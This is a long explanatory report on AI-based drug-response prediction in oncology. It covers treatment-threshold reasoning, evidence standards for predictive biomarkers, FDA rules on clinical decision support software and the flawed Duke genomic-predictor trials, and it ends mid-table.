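The ROME board discussed 897 patients with a potentially treatable mutation and kept 497 of them out of the randomised comparison. When several drugs were possible, the board considered each drug's side effects, the patient's other illnesses and earlier treatments, and the strength of the evidence. Side effects differed in number and kind. The most common severe one was diarrhoea on matched therapy and a shortage of infection-fighting white blood cells on standard treatment.

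Other illnesses can rule out a drug that would work against the tumour. If Maria already had numb feet from diabetes, a drug that damages nerves might leave her unable to walk safely. Her other medicines might also interact with the drug. The oncologist Maurie Markman doubts that any specialist can keep track of all this unaided. In *The Growing Role of AI in Cancer Care*, Markman (2026) compares AI to a "curbside opinion" from a colleague, which the doctor then weighs for the particular patient.

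The strength of the evidence matters because a plausible match may not help anyone. Marchetti and colleagues cite an earlier breast-cancer trial, SAFIR02-BREAST, in which only patients with matches in the top two tiers of the ESCAT scale benefited from targeted treatment. Even patients with a good match may not be able to get the drug. The experts whom Nittas and colleagues interviewed said that few patients benefit from targeted drugs, partly because insurers don't cover the drugs or patients don't meet the requirements.

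Patients also differ in what they want from the time they have left. *Patients' considerations of time toxicity when assessing cancer treatments with marginal benefit* (Gupta, Brundage and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 100 Canadian patients with advanced cancer. Each considered the same hypothetical offer of extra drug treatment, given in three-week cycles, that would delay the cancer's growth on scans without extending life. Forty-seven declined however long the delay, while 17 accepted even with no delay. When the treatment did extend life, 42 would accept it for two extra months of life, another 42 wanted more than two months, and 11 refused whatever the gain.

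Nearly half of the 100 patients brought up the time that treatment takes, without prompting from the interviewer. One, who lived outside the city, counted the travel as "36 lost days". Among those who mentioned time, 65% declined any treatment that would not extend life, compared with 31% of the others. All the patients had considered the same offer, so a better prediction of response would not have explained why their choices differed.

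### The treatment threshold

Doctors can use the threshold model to combine a probability with a patient's priorities. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer devised it for deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the model. The same reasoning works when the uncertainty is about whether the patient will respond to treatment.

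Let *p* be the probability that the patient responds. Let *B* be the net benefit if that happens, meaning what the patient gains from the response minus the burden of the side effects. Let *H* be the net harm if the patient does not respond and has only the side effects and the hospital visits. Both compare taking the drug with not taking it, and both use the same units. The drug is worth taking if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

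*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives *pB* > *H* − *pH*. Adding *pH* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *H*) > *H*, and dividing by *B* + *H* gives the threshold:

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

Suppose two patients each have a predicted 35% chance of response. The first coped well with earlier chemotherapy and badly wants more time. For this patient, the benefit of a response is four times the harm of a failed treatment, so *B* = 4 and *H* = 1. The threshold is 1/5, or 20%, and the patient takes the drug because 35% is above it. The second lives two hours from the hospital and would rather be at home. For this patient, the benefit and harm are equal, so *B* = 1 and *H* = 1. The threshold is 50%, and the patient declines because 35% is below it. Both choices are reasonable, even though the prediction is the same.

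A change in how someone feels about side effects can reverse the decision. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for these feelings. The first patient's net benefit of 4 might be a gain of 5 from the response minus 1 for the side effects. If the side effects began to bother the patient twice as much, *H* would rise to 2 and *B* would fall to 3. The threshold would then be 2/5, or 40%, and this patient would decline treatment too.

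The formula's largest omission is probably the other treatments, because a drug can pass the threshold and still be the wrong choice. Suppose the first patient could instead take a milder drug with a 30% chance of response, the same *B* of 4, and an *H* of only 0.2. Its expected net gain is 0.30 × 4 − 0.70 × 0.2 = 1.06, compared with 0.35 × 4 − 0.65 × 1 = 0.75 for the original drug. The milder drug is better even though the tumour is less likely to respond to it. The formula also ignores the order of treatments, which matters if taking one drug now would exclude the patient from a trial later.

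It assigns the same value to a response that lasts two months as to one that lasts two years, and no value to a tumour that merely stops growing. Doctors can't know *B* and *H* in advance for one patient, so they have to estimate them from groups of earlier patients. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting an outcome twice. A doctor would do this by using a drug's average survival gain over all patients as *B*, because that average already reflects how many of them responded.

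The probability *p* comes from groups of people as well. Barreñada and colleagues point out that one person belongs to countless groups, such as people of the same age or with the same mutation, and that the risk depends on which group the model uses. The disagreement between good models described earlier matters most when the estimate is near the threshold. If the estimate is 35% and the threshold is 33%, the formula gives little reason to prefer either choice.

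### Adding a treatment and withholding one

How strong the evidence for a prediction must be depends on what the doctor would do without the prediction. The requirement is lowest for patients in whom standard treatments have failed. *Feasibility and outcome of genomics-guided treatment selection in advanced cancer* (Ny, Fagman and colleagues, 2025) reports on MEGALiT, a Swedish trial for such patients. The trial's board matched 44 of 153 patients to a study drug based on their tumours' genes. Six of the 44 became too ill to start treatment. Of the 32 whose response the doctors could assess, two responded.

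That is a poor result, but the researchers saw no significant severe side effects from the drugs, and the patients had no established treatment to give up. They may still have missed a better option, since patients without a match who received a treatment of their doctor's choice lived a median of 11.8 months, compared with 7.4 months for those on the study drugs. Patients were not assigned to these groups at random, so the difference may come from the patients rather than the drugs.

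A wrong prediction does more harm if a doctor uses it to withhold a treatment that is known to work. In the earlier example, six of the 100 patients would have missed a drug that would have helped them. Such mistakes are also hard to discover. The next scan shows when a drug has failed, but no scan can show how a patient would have done on a drug she never received.

Withholding treatment can even make a harmful model look better, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) explain in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to relieve symptoms in patients near the end of life. To reduce over-treatment, the hospital reserves it for those with the longest expected survival, using a model that predicts survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops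 treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats the wrong patients.

The table adds invented figures to this example. The two groups have equal numbers of patients, and the percentages show the share of patients alive after six months.

| Policy | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | AUROC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
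| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 70% | 30% | 0.70 |

Under the new policy, a fifth of the patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months when they would otherwise have lived longer. The model's AUROC nevertheless rises, because survival now differs more between the two groups. A hospital that monitored only discrimination would conclude that the model was working well. A calibration check would at least reveal a change, since the model predicted 50% survival for a group in which 30% now survive. But a well-calibrated model is not necessarily useful. In the simplified setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed anyone's outcome. The harm they warn of could occur in practice, because doctors already use prognostic scores in small-cell lung cancer to avoid treating patients whose outlook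 is poor.

The two uses therefore call for different trials. *Predictors of Benefit from Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Urothelial Carcinoma* distinguishes three standards of evidence:

- A trial restricted to patients with the marker can show that treating them works, but it "establishes nothing about marker-negative patients".
- A trial that includes patients with and without the marker can show whether the treatment's effect differs between them.
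- A trial that compares marker-guided care with unguided care can show whether using the marker is better than not using it.

Evidence about patients with a marker can justify adding a drug to their treatment, but a doctor needs evidence about patients without the marker before withholding a proven drug from them.

Experts don't fully agree on how much evidence a predictive AI marker needs. *ESMO basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in oncology (EBAI)*, by Aldea, Salto-Tellez and colleagues, reports the votes of a panel of 37. The panel requires developers to compare at least two treatment groups, or to compare the marker with an established predictive one. It also requires a prospective trial if the marker will guide the use of a new treatment. For standard treatments, a majority thought that a marker that predicts response might need a prospective trial, and that past data could be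 enough for one that identifies resistance, but neither view reached the 75% required for consensus.

The panel is lenient about resistance markers, even though they are a reason to withhold a drug. It argues that doctors already know the effects of standard treatments well, so careful analysis of past patients can test whether the marker changes them. This argument is convincing if the data come from a randomised trial that included patients with and without the marker, but weaker if they come from hospital records, where doctors chose who received the drug. Ben Westphalen, who chairs ESMO's precision oncology task force, told ESMO's news service that such records should never replace prospective data, and that doctors must strictly avoid using unvalidated tools as a reason to depart from standard care.

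The ArteraAI Prostate Test has the stronger kind of evidence. It uses biopsy slides and clinical data to identify men with localised prostate cancer who benefit from a short course of hormone-blocking treatment. Its developers validated it with data from a phase III randomised trial, in which the treatment significantly reduced distant spread only in men with a positive test result. This supports sparing the other men the treatment, although the lack of a significant effect doesn't prove that it wouldn't help them.

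Many treatment decisions involve giving one drug and withholding another. In advanced pancreatic cancer, *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* notes, doctors choose between two standard chemotherapy combinations based on the patient's general fitness, so a prediction favouring one would also be a reason not to give the other. If Maria takes the model's drug after docetaxel has failed, the prediction adds an option, but if she takes it first, she postpones the standard treatment and may never be well enough to receive it. In ROME, 74 patients in the standard group never switched to matched therapy. Of these, 33 had deteriorated rapidly and 25 had died before they could switch.

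### Does the judgement have to stay human?

Some people argue that a human must make the decision because the right treatment depends on what the patient values, which a model that predicts response doesn't take into account. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* describes the danger of ignoring those values as a return to paternalism, in which the "computer knows best". Most algorithms recommend the treatment that maximises life expectancy, but a patient may prefer the one that minimises pain.

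This is a good argument against acting on a response prediction alone, but it doesn't follow that a human has to do the rest of the weighing, because developers could model side effects and preferences too. In *Trade-offs between overall survival and side effects*, Bullen, Ryan and colleagues (2024) asked 105 UK women with breast cancer to choose between hypothetical treatments, and estimated from their choices how much each feature mattered. On average, the women would give up about 12 percentage points of one-year survival to avoid moderate hand-foot syndrome, a painful skin condition, and about 6 points to avoid moderate diarrhoea. A program could collect one patient's answers, combine them with another model's estimate of the side effects, and calculate *B*, *H* and the threshold. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* presents this as an opportunity, because the values behind a decision would become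 explicit instead of being left unspoken or decided by doctors.

Doctors may also misjudge what patients want. *Evaluating Patient Preferences for Clinical Trial Endpoints in Early-Stage Cancer* cites a study in China in which people with lung cancer gave less weight to survival than their relatives or oncologists did. A questionnaire might well reflect Maria's preferences better than the guess of an oncologist who has only ten minutes with her.

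Today's models of patients' preferences are crude. A third of the women in the UK study always chose the treatment with the best survival, so average preferences describe many of them poorly. Preferences also change with experience. In a 2020 survey, breast-cancer patients who had had more than six lines of therapy cared more about serious side effects and the burden of treatment than those who had had one. But a program could record a patient's preferences again before every decision, so these problems are mostly reasons to build better models.

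Some of the work would remain even if the models were excellent. Maria would still have to make the choice herself, even if a model had predicted it correctly, and a later section covers her consent. She may not want an AI tool involved at all, and *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care* (Macri and Roberts, 2023) explains how clinicians can discuss that choice with patients. Her oncologist would still have to check that the model suits a patient like her and that its input data are correct. Maria may also need to talk before she knows what she wants, and a questionnaire she fills in before then would record an opinion she doesn't really hold.

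A later section examines whether clinicians improve the software's advice when they change it. If they usually made it worse, that would be a good reason to leave the calculations to the program, but Maria would still decide whether to take the drug.

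## Which predictions US law treats as decision support

US law excludes some advisory software from the definition of a medical device, but software does not qualify just because a clinician makes the final decision, as Maria's oncologist does. For software that helps to choose cancer drugs, the exclusion usually depends on the kind of data the software analyses. A program that analyses a file of Maria's mutations performs a device function, which the FDA can regulate. If her oncologist instead types in a mutation and the program looks up approved drugs for it, the program may count as non-device decision support, which a developer can sell without FDA review.

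### The four criteria

Congress created the exclusion in December 2016, as part of the 21st Century Cures Act. It is now section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in title 21 of the U.S. Code. Decision-support software has to meet four criteria, all of which concern the software's intended purpose rather than how a particular doctor uses it:

- The input criterion: the software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (a test on a sample such as blood or tissue), or a pattern or signal from a "signal acquisition system".
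- The information criterion: it displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical studies and guidelines.
- The recommendation criterion: it supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- The independent-review criterion: it enables that professional to examine the basis of the recommendations, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them.

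Software that fails any of these criteria is a device function if it also meets the general definition of a device, which covers products for diagnosing or treating disease. A drug-response model meant for patient care meets that definition.

The statute leaves many questions open, such as what counts as a "pattern". The agency's current answers are in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document dated 29 January 2026. It made only a minor correction to the 6 January version, which had replaced one from September 2022. The guidance describes the agency's current thinking but doesn't bind the FDA or anyone else, so a developer may take a different approach that satisfies the statute. Most developers probably follow the guidance anyway, because the FDA decides when to enforce the law.

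The law applies to each function of a product separately. Suppose a hospital buys one package that displays treatment guidelines and analyses sequencing files. The FDA can regulate only the analysis, although it may consider how the guideline display affects it.

Congress also allowed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to bring excluded software back under device rules by order, after finding that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The Secretary must publish the evidence and allow at least 30 days for public comment. The exclusion does not cover software that meets the criteria for class III, the highest-risk class of device.

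### What the FDA changed in 2026

Under the 2022 guidance, software failed the recommendation criterion if it gave a clinician one answer instead of a list of options. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the 2022 guidance with the new version. The table summarises the main differences.

| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails the recommendation criterion | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria |
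| A risk score for a disease | Fails the recommendation criterion | The FDA deleted this statement and lists some risk scores among the functions it does not intend to regulate |
| Medical information about a patient | What clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients | Can also include other information, if accepted sources support its relevance to care |
| Explaining the algorithm | Detailed disclosure | A summary suited to the user, with the most relevant information first |

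The FDA also moved its discussion of urgent decisions from the recommendation criterion to the independent-review criterion. Gonzalez and Newberger think this makes little practical difference, because software that fails either criterion is a device function.

Under the new policy on single recommendations, the FDA exercises enforcement discretion, meaning it chooses not to enforce a rule that still applies. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, describes software that gives a single recommendation as potentially non-device. Gonzalez and Newberger, who read the guidance more precisely, write that such software is still a device function and that the FDA can start regulating it again. A developer who relies on the policy is therefore less protected from regulation than one whose software meets all four criteria.

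One of the FDA's examples is software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency does not intend to regulate this software, but would if it also used genetic variants whose relevance to the recommendation is not established, or if it predicted the risk for the next 24 hours. Another example is software that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant. The FDA does not intend to regulate this software either, unless it adds medical images, genomic data or other sources that are not well understood and accepted for that use.

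Enforcement discretion would rarely help the developer of a model like Maria's. The software has to meet the criteria in every other respect, and a model that analyses sequencing data does not. A patient in Maria's position also usually has several reasonable options, such as docetaxel, a clinical trial or no further drug treatment. The FDA gives no general test for when only one option is clinically appropriate, so developers have to judge from its examples.

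The guidance treats software that gives recommendations to patients or their caregivers as a device function, whatever data it uses, because the recommendation criterion covers only health care professionals. That group includes nurses, pharmacists and technologists as well as doctors. The FDA gives the example of a program that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes. A ranking of chemotherapies could therefore be non-device decision support when an oncologist uses it, but a device function in an app that Maria uses at home. Under separate policies, the FDA chooses not to enforce device rules for some lower-risk software for patients and caregivers.

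### Why the input data usually decide the matter

The statute puts the input criterion before the others, as an exception. Software that analyses one of the listed kinds of data cannot qualify for the exclusion, even if its predictions are well explained and a clinician reviews them carefully. Under the FDA's reading of "pattern" and "medical image", the exception covers most of the data used to predict drug response.

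The FDA considers a pattern to be multiple, sequential or repeated measurements. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, which non-device software may analyse, while a stream of readings from a wearable glucose monitor is a pattern. The agency acknowledges a continuum between the two.

A sequencing machine records fluorescent signals from tagged DNA. Software turns these into a sequence and then into a list of the patient's genetic variants, often in a variant call format (VCF) file. The FDA counts both the sequence and the list as patterns, even if the list is filtered to include only variants associated with disease. Software that assesses the clinical relevance of those variants therefore fails the input criterion.

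Medical images include pathology slides, CT, MRI and X-ray scans, and any other image acquired or analysed for a medical purpose. TumorSight Risk, the breast-cancer tool described earlier, analyses an MRI scan, so it could not have used the exclusion even though it leaves every treatment decision to the doctor.

Once a person or an authorised test has turned the data into a stated result, that result counts as medical information. A radiologist's written report is medical information, although the scan is not. The FDA also gives an example of non-device software that uses a patient's BRCA1 status (whether she has a mutation that raises the risk of breast cancer) from her medical record to suggest more frequent mammograms. The software receives only the conclusion of the genetic test.

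There is a reasonable case for treating a typed test result differently from a variant file, even though the same mutation might appear in either. When a clinician enters the result of an authorised test, someone has already checked that the test measures what it should. A program that analyses a variant file has to identify which of many entries matter, and a doctor who sees only the recommended drug may not notice an error. The rule is still a crude guide to risk, because it covers a program that looks up one well-known mutation in a file but not one that ranks chemotherapies from a patient's diagnosis based on weak studies.

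Software does not become a device function just by predicting how a patient will respond to a drug. Cooley lists such prediction among the features of device software, but the guidance contains no rule to that effect. In one of the guidance's non-device examples, software uses ordinary medical information to determine which class of over-the-counter allergy drug is likely to work best for a patient. A cancer model that used only similar information could in principle also qualify as non-device software. But the benchmarks described earlier suggest that predictions about individual tumours depend heavily on gene activity, which laboratories commonly measure by sequencing.

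### Five tools for choosing a cancer drug

The table applies these rules to five kinds of software. The FDA gives the first three as examples, and the status of the last two is an inference from the agency's reasoning.

| Tool | Data it analyses | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches an EGFR test result to approved drugs | Result of an FDA-authorised test, entered by a clinician | Non-device, if it allows independent review | FDA example |
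| Ranks approved chemotherapies by published outcomes | Diagnosis and demographics | Non-device, if it allows independent review | FDA example |
| Recommends approved drugs from a variant file | VCF file from a sequencing machine | Device function | FDA example |
| Neural network that predicts response from gene activity | RNA sequencing data | Device function | Inference |
| Model that predicts response from tissue | Scanned pathology slides | Device function | Inference |

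Mutations in the EGFR gene can drive the growth of lung cancer, and several drugs block the protein the gene encodes. In the FDA's example, a clinician enters the EGFR mutation that an authorised test has found in a patient with non-small-cell lung cancer. The software then lists the approved drugs whose labels refer to that test. The example covers only patients with the disease in which the test was validated. It resembles the BRAF lookup described earlier, and an oncologist can check the list against the drugs' labels.

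The chemotherapy tool searches a database of clinical studies using the patient's diagnosis and demographics, then ranks the drugs approved for that type of cancer by reported outcomes. The FDA accepts a prioritised list as a set of recommendations, so the tool meets the recommendation criterion. The agency's example doesn't cover drugs approved only for a different cancer, such as the drug Maria's model ranked highest.

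The variant-file tool is a device function because it analyses a pattern from a sequencing machine, even though it also recommends only approved treatments and could well name the same drug as the EGFR tool for the same patient. It also fails the information criterion, because the FDA says such a file is not medical information. The tool would fail both criteria even if an oncologist approved each recommendation.

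The guidance is unclear about a common case that falls between these tools. Maria's oncologist has a signed laboratory report that lists mutations from a panel of cancer genes, and could type them into a program that searches for matching drugs. The BRCA1 example suggests that a genetic result from the medical record can be medical information. But the FDA generally accepts test results as medical information when clinicians use them in line with FDA-required labelling, which a test developed by a hospital may not have. A developer would be wise to ask the FDA before relying on either reading.

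The inference is fairly strong for the neural network that reads RNA-sequencing data. Sequencing machines produce these data too, and the activity levels of 15,000 genes are certainly multiple measurements. The model receives a finished table of activity levels rather than the machine's raw output, but a variant file isn't raw output either, and the FDA still treats it as a pattern. The network might also fail the recommendation criterion if it only reported the chance of response to one drug, and the independent-review criterion if it didn't explain the basis for its estimate.

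The inference is even stronger for slides, because the FDA treats pathology images as medical images and lists software that counts cells on digital slides as an example of a device function. A model that predicts drug response from slides analyses the same kind of image for a more consequential purpose. The TROP2 test described earlier also analyses slides, so it too would fail the input criterion.

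These rules may encourage developers to split their products into two functions. One could analyse the sequencing data and report named mutations, and the FDA would regulate it as a device. The other could match those mutations to drug labels without being regulated as a device. The oncologist could then check the intermediate result, which is useful for a known mutation. This split would not work for a model like Maria's, which has no short list of findings to pass on.

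### What independent review requires

Software that passes the other criteria still has to let the clinician examine the basis of its recommendations. The FDA recommends that developers provide the following information, in the software or its labelling:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the data it needs about the patient, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and what quality they must have
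- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including whose data they used and how well it worked
- details of the individual case, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected values

Developers can satisfy the statute in other ways, and some may need to test whether users understand the explanation. Information about missing values would guard against the error described earlier, where software treats a missing marker as negative.

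Two of the FDA's examples are nearly identical, but only one counts as decision support. The first is the chemotherapy tool from the table, which gives the oncologist the full reports of the clinical studies, explains how its developers selected them, and summarises the strength of each, including the number of patients and whether the trial was randomised. It also explains the basis of the ranking, identifies the studies that most closely match the patient, and lists the warnings on each drug's label. An oncologist who doubted the top recommendation could read the report of the trial behind it and find, for instance, that the trial had enrolled only patients much younger than Maria.

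The other example similarly ranks depression treatments, using a database of clinical studies and the patient's medical record. It identifies its users, its patients and the information it takes from the record, and the decision is not urgent. But it doesn't provide the full study reports, identify the studies closest to the patient or list the warnings for each drug, so the FDA classifies it as a device function. Both tools could use the same ranking method, so leaving out this information can be enough to change the software's legal status.

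Another example is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, based on the patient's medical record and the written findings. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and its labelling describes its purpose, users, patients and outputs. Despite the large training set, it fails for three reasons. The clinician cannot tell exactly which information the software considers. The labelling does not specify whether the validation data were independent of the training data or how the cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity. The software also does not identify the key variables behind each recommendation.

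It is harder to know what would satisfy this test for a neural network. The FDA lists AI and machine learning among the acceptable methods, and asks for a summary of the approach rather than every weight in the model. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this as a relief for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms. But the FDA also wants clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to each patient. If Maria's model listed the ten genes that most influenced its 34% prediction, her oncologist still could not work out whether 34% was right, only whether the model had performed well in similar patients.

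That is a weaker review than reading the trial behind a recommendation, although doctors often trust laboratory tests on a similar basis. It is still unclear whether it satisfies the statute. The answer matters little for models that analyse sequencing data or slides, which are device functions anyway, but it will matter more if developers produce useful models from ordinary medical records.

Independent review also takes time. The FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can allow it, because the user is unlikely to have enough time. The agency bases this partly on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. A clinician may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. The FDA holds that this tendency grows in urgent situations, when the user cannot adequately consider other information. A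 later section covers experiments on how clinicians respond to such advice.

Choosing Maria's next drug takes days, so urgency would not disqualify the software. But doctors may still give a non-urgent decision little attention. The hospital meetings in Beijing described earlier, for example, left too little time per patient to read several trial reports. In the chemotherapy example, the FDA assumes that the oncologist has enough time and training to assess the studies. The legal test concerns what the developer lets doctors review, so software can pass it even if busy doctors rarely open the reports.

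### The objection that the 2022 guidance exceeded the law

The 2022 guidance angered many software developers. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the FDA in February 2023 to withdraw it. According to MedTech Dive, a trade news site, the group wanted the agency to accept software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, and not to treat software as a device just because a decision is urgent. The group also called the guidance an "end run around" the Cures Act, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. But Bayesian Health, which makes software to detect sepsis, and the Mayo Clinic found the added clarity helpful.

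A second petition raised a constitutional objection. BioWorld's *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal* reports that Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, accused the FDA of disregarding the First Amendment. On this view, software that gives information to a doctor is speech, and the government needs a strong justification to restrict it.

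Bill Cassidy, then the senior Republican on the Senate health committee, argued more specifically in a letter (Senate HELP Committee, 2024) that the FDA had expanded its authority without showing that the software was reasonably likely to cause serious harm. Congress requires that finding before an order can bring excluded software back under device rules. Cassidy also asked what evidence the agency had reviewed on automation bias and whether it knew of any resulting harm to patients. He worried about small medical practices that write their own software and have never dealt with the FDA.

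The FDA rejected both petitions in January 2025. Ropes & Gray's *The Biden Administration's Swan Song on Digital Health* (2025) summarises its replies. The agency said it had followed the plain language of the statute, and noted that Congress used the plural "recommendations". It responded to the claim that it was impeding innovation by saying that innovation is meaningless without assurance that devices are safe and effective. It also denied that the software's outputs are protected speech, and said its guidance would be lawful even if they were.

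The statute's plural "recommendations" is a weak argument against software that gives a single answer, since a program that suggests one treatment for each of a hundred patients also provides recommendations. The FDA's better argument is that the software must support a professional's judgement, and a single answer gives the professional less to weigh. But the independent-review criterion already addresses that problem, so a blanket rule against single answers seems stricter than the statute requires.

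Cassidy's point about the missing finding of harm is less persuasive as it stands. The order procedure applies to software that meets the four criteria, but the FDA held that the software did not meet them. If the agency read the criteria correctly, it needed no such finding. The procedure does give the critics some support on urgency, because before issuing an order the Secretary must consider whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the recommendation. This suggests that Congress may have expected some software that leaves little time for review to meet the criteria, and wanted the government to handle it case by case.

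The complaint about evidence also has merit. Cooley notes that the FDA still supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper, published by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. One such paper is a weak basis for a rule about hospitals, though the concern may still be right. The independent-review criterion would exist even without the FDA's concern, because Congress wrote into the statute that clinicians should not have to rely primarily on the software.

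This did little to weaken the FDA's authority over drug-response models that use sequencing data or slides. The arguments about single recommendations and urgency concern other criteria. To keep such a model outside device rules, a developer would have to challenge the agency's reading of "pattern" or argue that a scanned slide is not a medical image, which would be difficult.

### The worry that the 2026 guidance is too loose

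*Stranger Things* (National Law Review, 2026) points out that the FDA gave up part of its position a year after defending it. The article comes from Epstein Becker Green, the law firm that had filed the industry petition. It welcomes the changes but warns that opponents could make use of the fact that the agency had not invited public comment first. Critics had made a similar complaint about the 2022 version, which differed considerably from the draft the public had seen.

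Martin Makary, then the FDA commissioner, announced the new guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the agency had often been too cautious about low-risk software. But they ask whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety to some extent, since risk scores and likely diagnoses can harm patients if nobody has validated them properly.

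Other lawyers consider the change modest. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), Covington notes that the FDA kept many of its existing policies and does not see a fundamental shift towards deregulation. A second article in the National Law Review predicts that the remaining safeguards will limit the effect.

Covington's assessment seems right for the models this field mostly studies. The FDA did not relax its treatment of variant files, sequencing data or slides, and it repeatedly excluded genomic data and images from its new enforcement policy. The worry is more justified for software that ranks cancer drugs using the diagnosis, age, earlier treatments and routine blood tests. A developer can conclude that such software meets all four criteria and market it without the FDA checking the explanation or the validation. The Secretary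 could still issue an order later, but only after finding that serious harm was reasonably likely.

The guidance may also need revision for newer kinds of AI. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The paper contains 26 questions for the public and is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the discussion paper's ideas partly overlap with the agency's approach to decision support. One topic is whether AI agents that carry out several steps on their own, with fewer opportunities for human review, need additional oversight.

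That is hard to fit into a law that relies on a professional to review each recommendation. If an agent gathers Maria's records, chooses which studies to search and then presents a ranked list, her oncologist would need to review the earlier steps as well as the list. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, and that their advice differed widely. The FDA's top priorities for fiscal year 2027 include drafting guidance on generative AI and completing its guidance on how developers should manage AI devices over their lifetime, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

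## Tests that choose the drug: the Duke trials, FDA review and laboratory tests

Between 2007 and 2010, doctors at Duke University in North Carolina ran three clinical trials that used machine-learning models to help choose patients' chemotherapy. The models turned out to be worthless. Two statisticians in Texas had questioned the method before the first patient enrolled. The trials also had a scientific review committee, an ethics board and a safety monitoring board, as well as the treating doctors. The case is the best-documented failure of human oversight in this field and led to much stricter advice on when a model is ready to guide treatment.

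### The Duke method

Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke introduced the method in *Nature Medicine* in 2006. *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009) describes how it worked. The Duke team started with the NCI-60, a US government panel of cancer cell lines with public data on how each line responds to every chemotherapy in use. For a given drug, they picked the most sensitive and the most resistant lines and looked for the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups. They used those genes to fit a model that classified a tumour as sensitive or resistant from the patient's gene activity.

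The groups of cell lines were small. A later study that applied the method to temozolomide, a melanoma drug, selected 45 genes by comparing nine resistant lines with six sensitive ones. Models trained on cell lines often do badly in patients, as an earlier section explained, but the Duke team and its collaborators reported excellent results. In one breast-cancer study, they suggested that their predictions could have raised the response rate from 44% to 70%. *Discover* magazine listed the work among the top six genetics stories of 2006.

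### The errors that two statisticians reconstructed

Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes worked at MD Anderson Cancer Center, where colleagues wanted to use the method. The published description was too vague to follow, so Baggerly and Coombes worked out which cell lines and genes the Duke team had used by comparing the team's files and figures with public data.

They found that the Duke team had repeatedly swapped the labels "sensitive" and "resistant". A model trained on swapped labels recommends the drug to the patients least likely to benefit from it. The team tested its doxorubicin model on leukaemia samples from another group's study of a closely related drug. That group had classed 94 patients as sensitive and 28 as resistant, but the Duke paper listed 23 as sensitive and 99 as resistant. The training file listed the cell line NCI/ADR-RES as sensitive, although its name stands for resistance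 to doxorubicin. The labels for pemetrexed, a lung-cancer drug, were also reversed.

Only 84 of the 122 leukaemia samples were distinct. One sample appeared four times, labelled sensitive once and resistant three times. The Duke team published a correction and posted a new list of 95 samples, but 15 of those were duplicates, and six samples had contradictory labels.

The list of 45 genes for cisplatin had a different fault. For 41 of them, the team had named the gene one row away from the correct one in the data table. The software had not selected the other four, and the laboratory chip behind the data did not measure two of them. Yet these four, which included the DNA-repair genes ERCC1 and ERCC4, were the ones the Duke paper had cited as a sign that the model made biological sense. An oncologist who checked the list would have been reassured by genes that the software had not selected.

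The team also combined predictions for single drugs into a prediction for a four-drug treatment. Baggerly and Coombes inferred the formula from a spreadsheet:

*P*(combination) = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₃ + *P*₄ − *P*₁*P*₂*P*₃*P*₄

If each of the four drugs has a 50% chance of working, the formula gives 2 − 0.0625 = 1.94, which is impossible for a probability. If the drugs worked independently, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. The formula gave every patient a value above 1, so the team rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1.

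The best single predictor in the breast-cancer study had a published AUROC of 0.94, but Baggerly and Coombes could get only 0.35, which is worse than guessing. The predictor was for cyclophosphamide, which has no direct effect on cells in a dish because the body must first convert it into its active form. Cell lines therefore cannot show which tumours are sensitive to it.

When the two statisticians applied the whole method without these errors, its predictions were no better than chance.

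### How the trials stopped, restarted and ended

The Institute of Medicine, an independent US advisory body, gives the fullest account of the three trials in *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012). The table lists them.

| Patients | Drugs the models covered | Planned | Enrolled by July 2010 | Ended |
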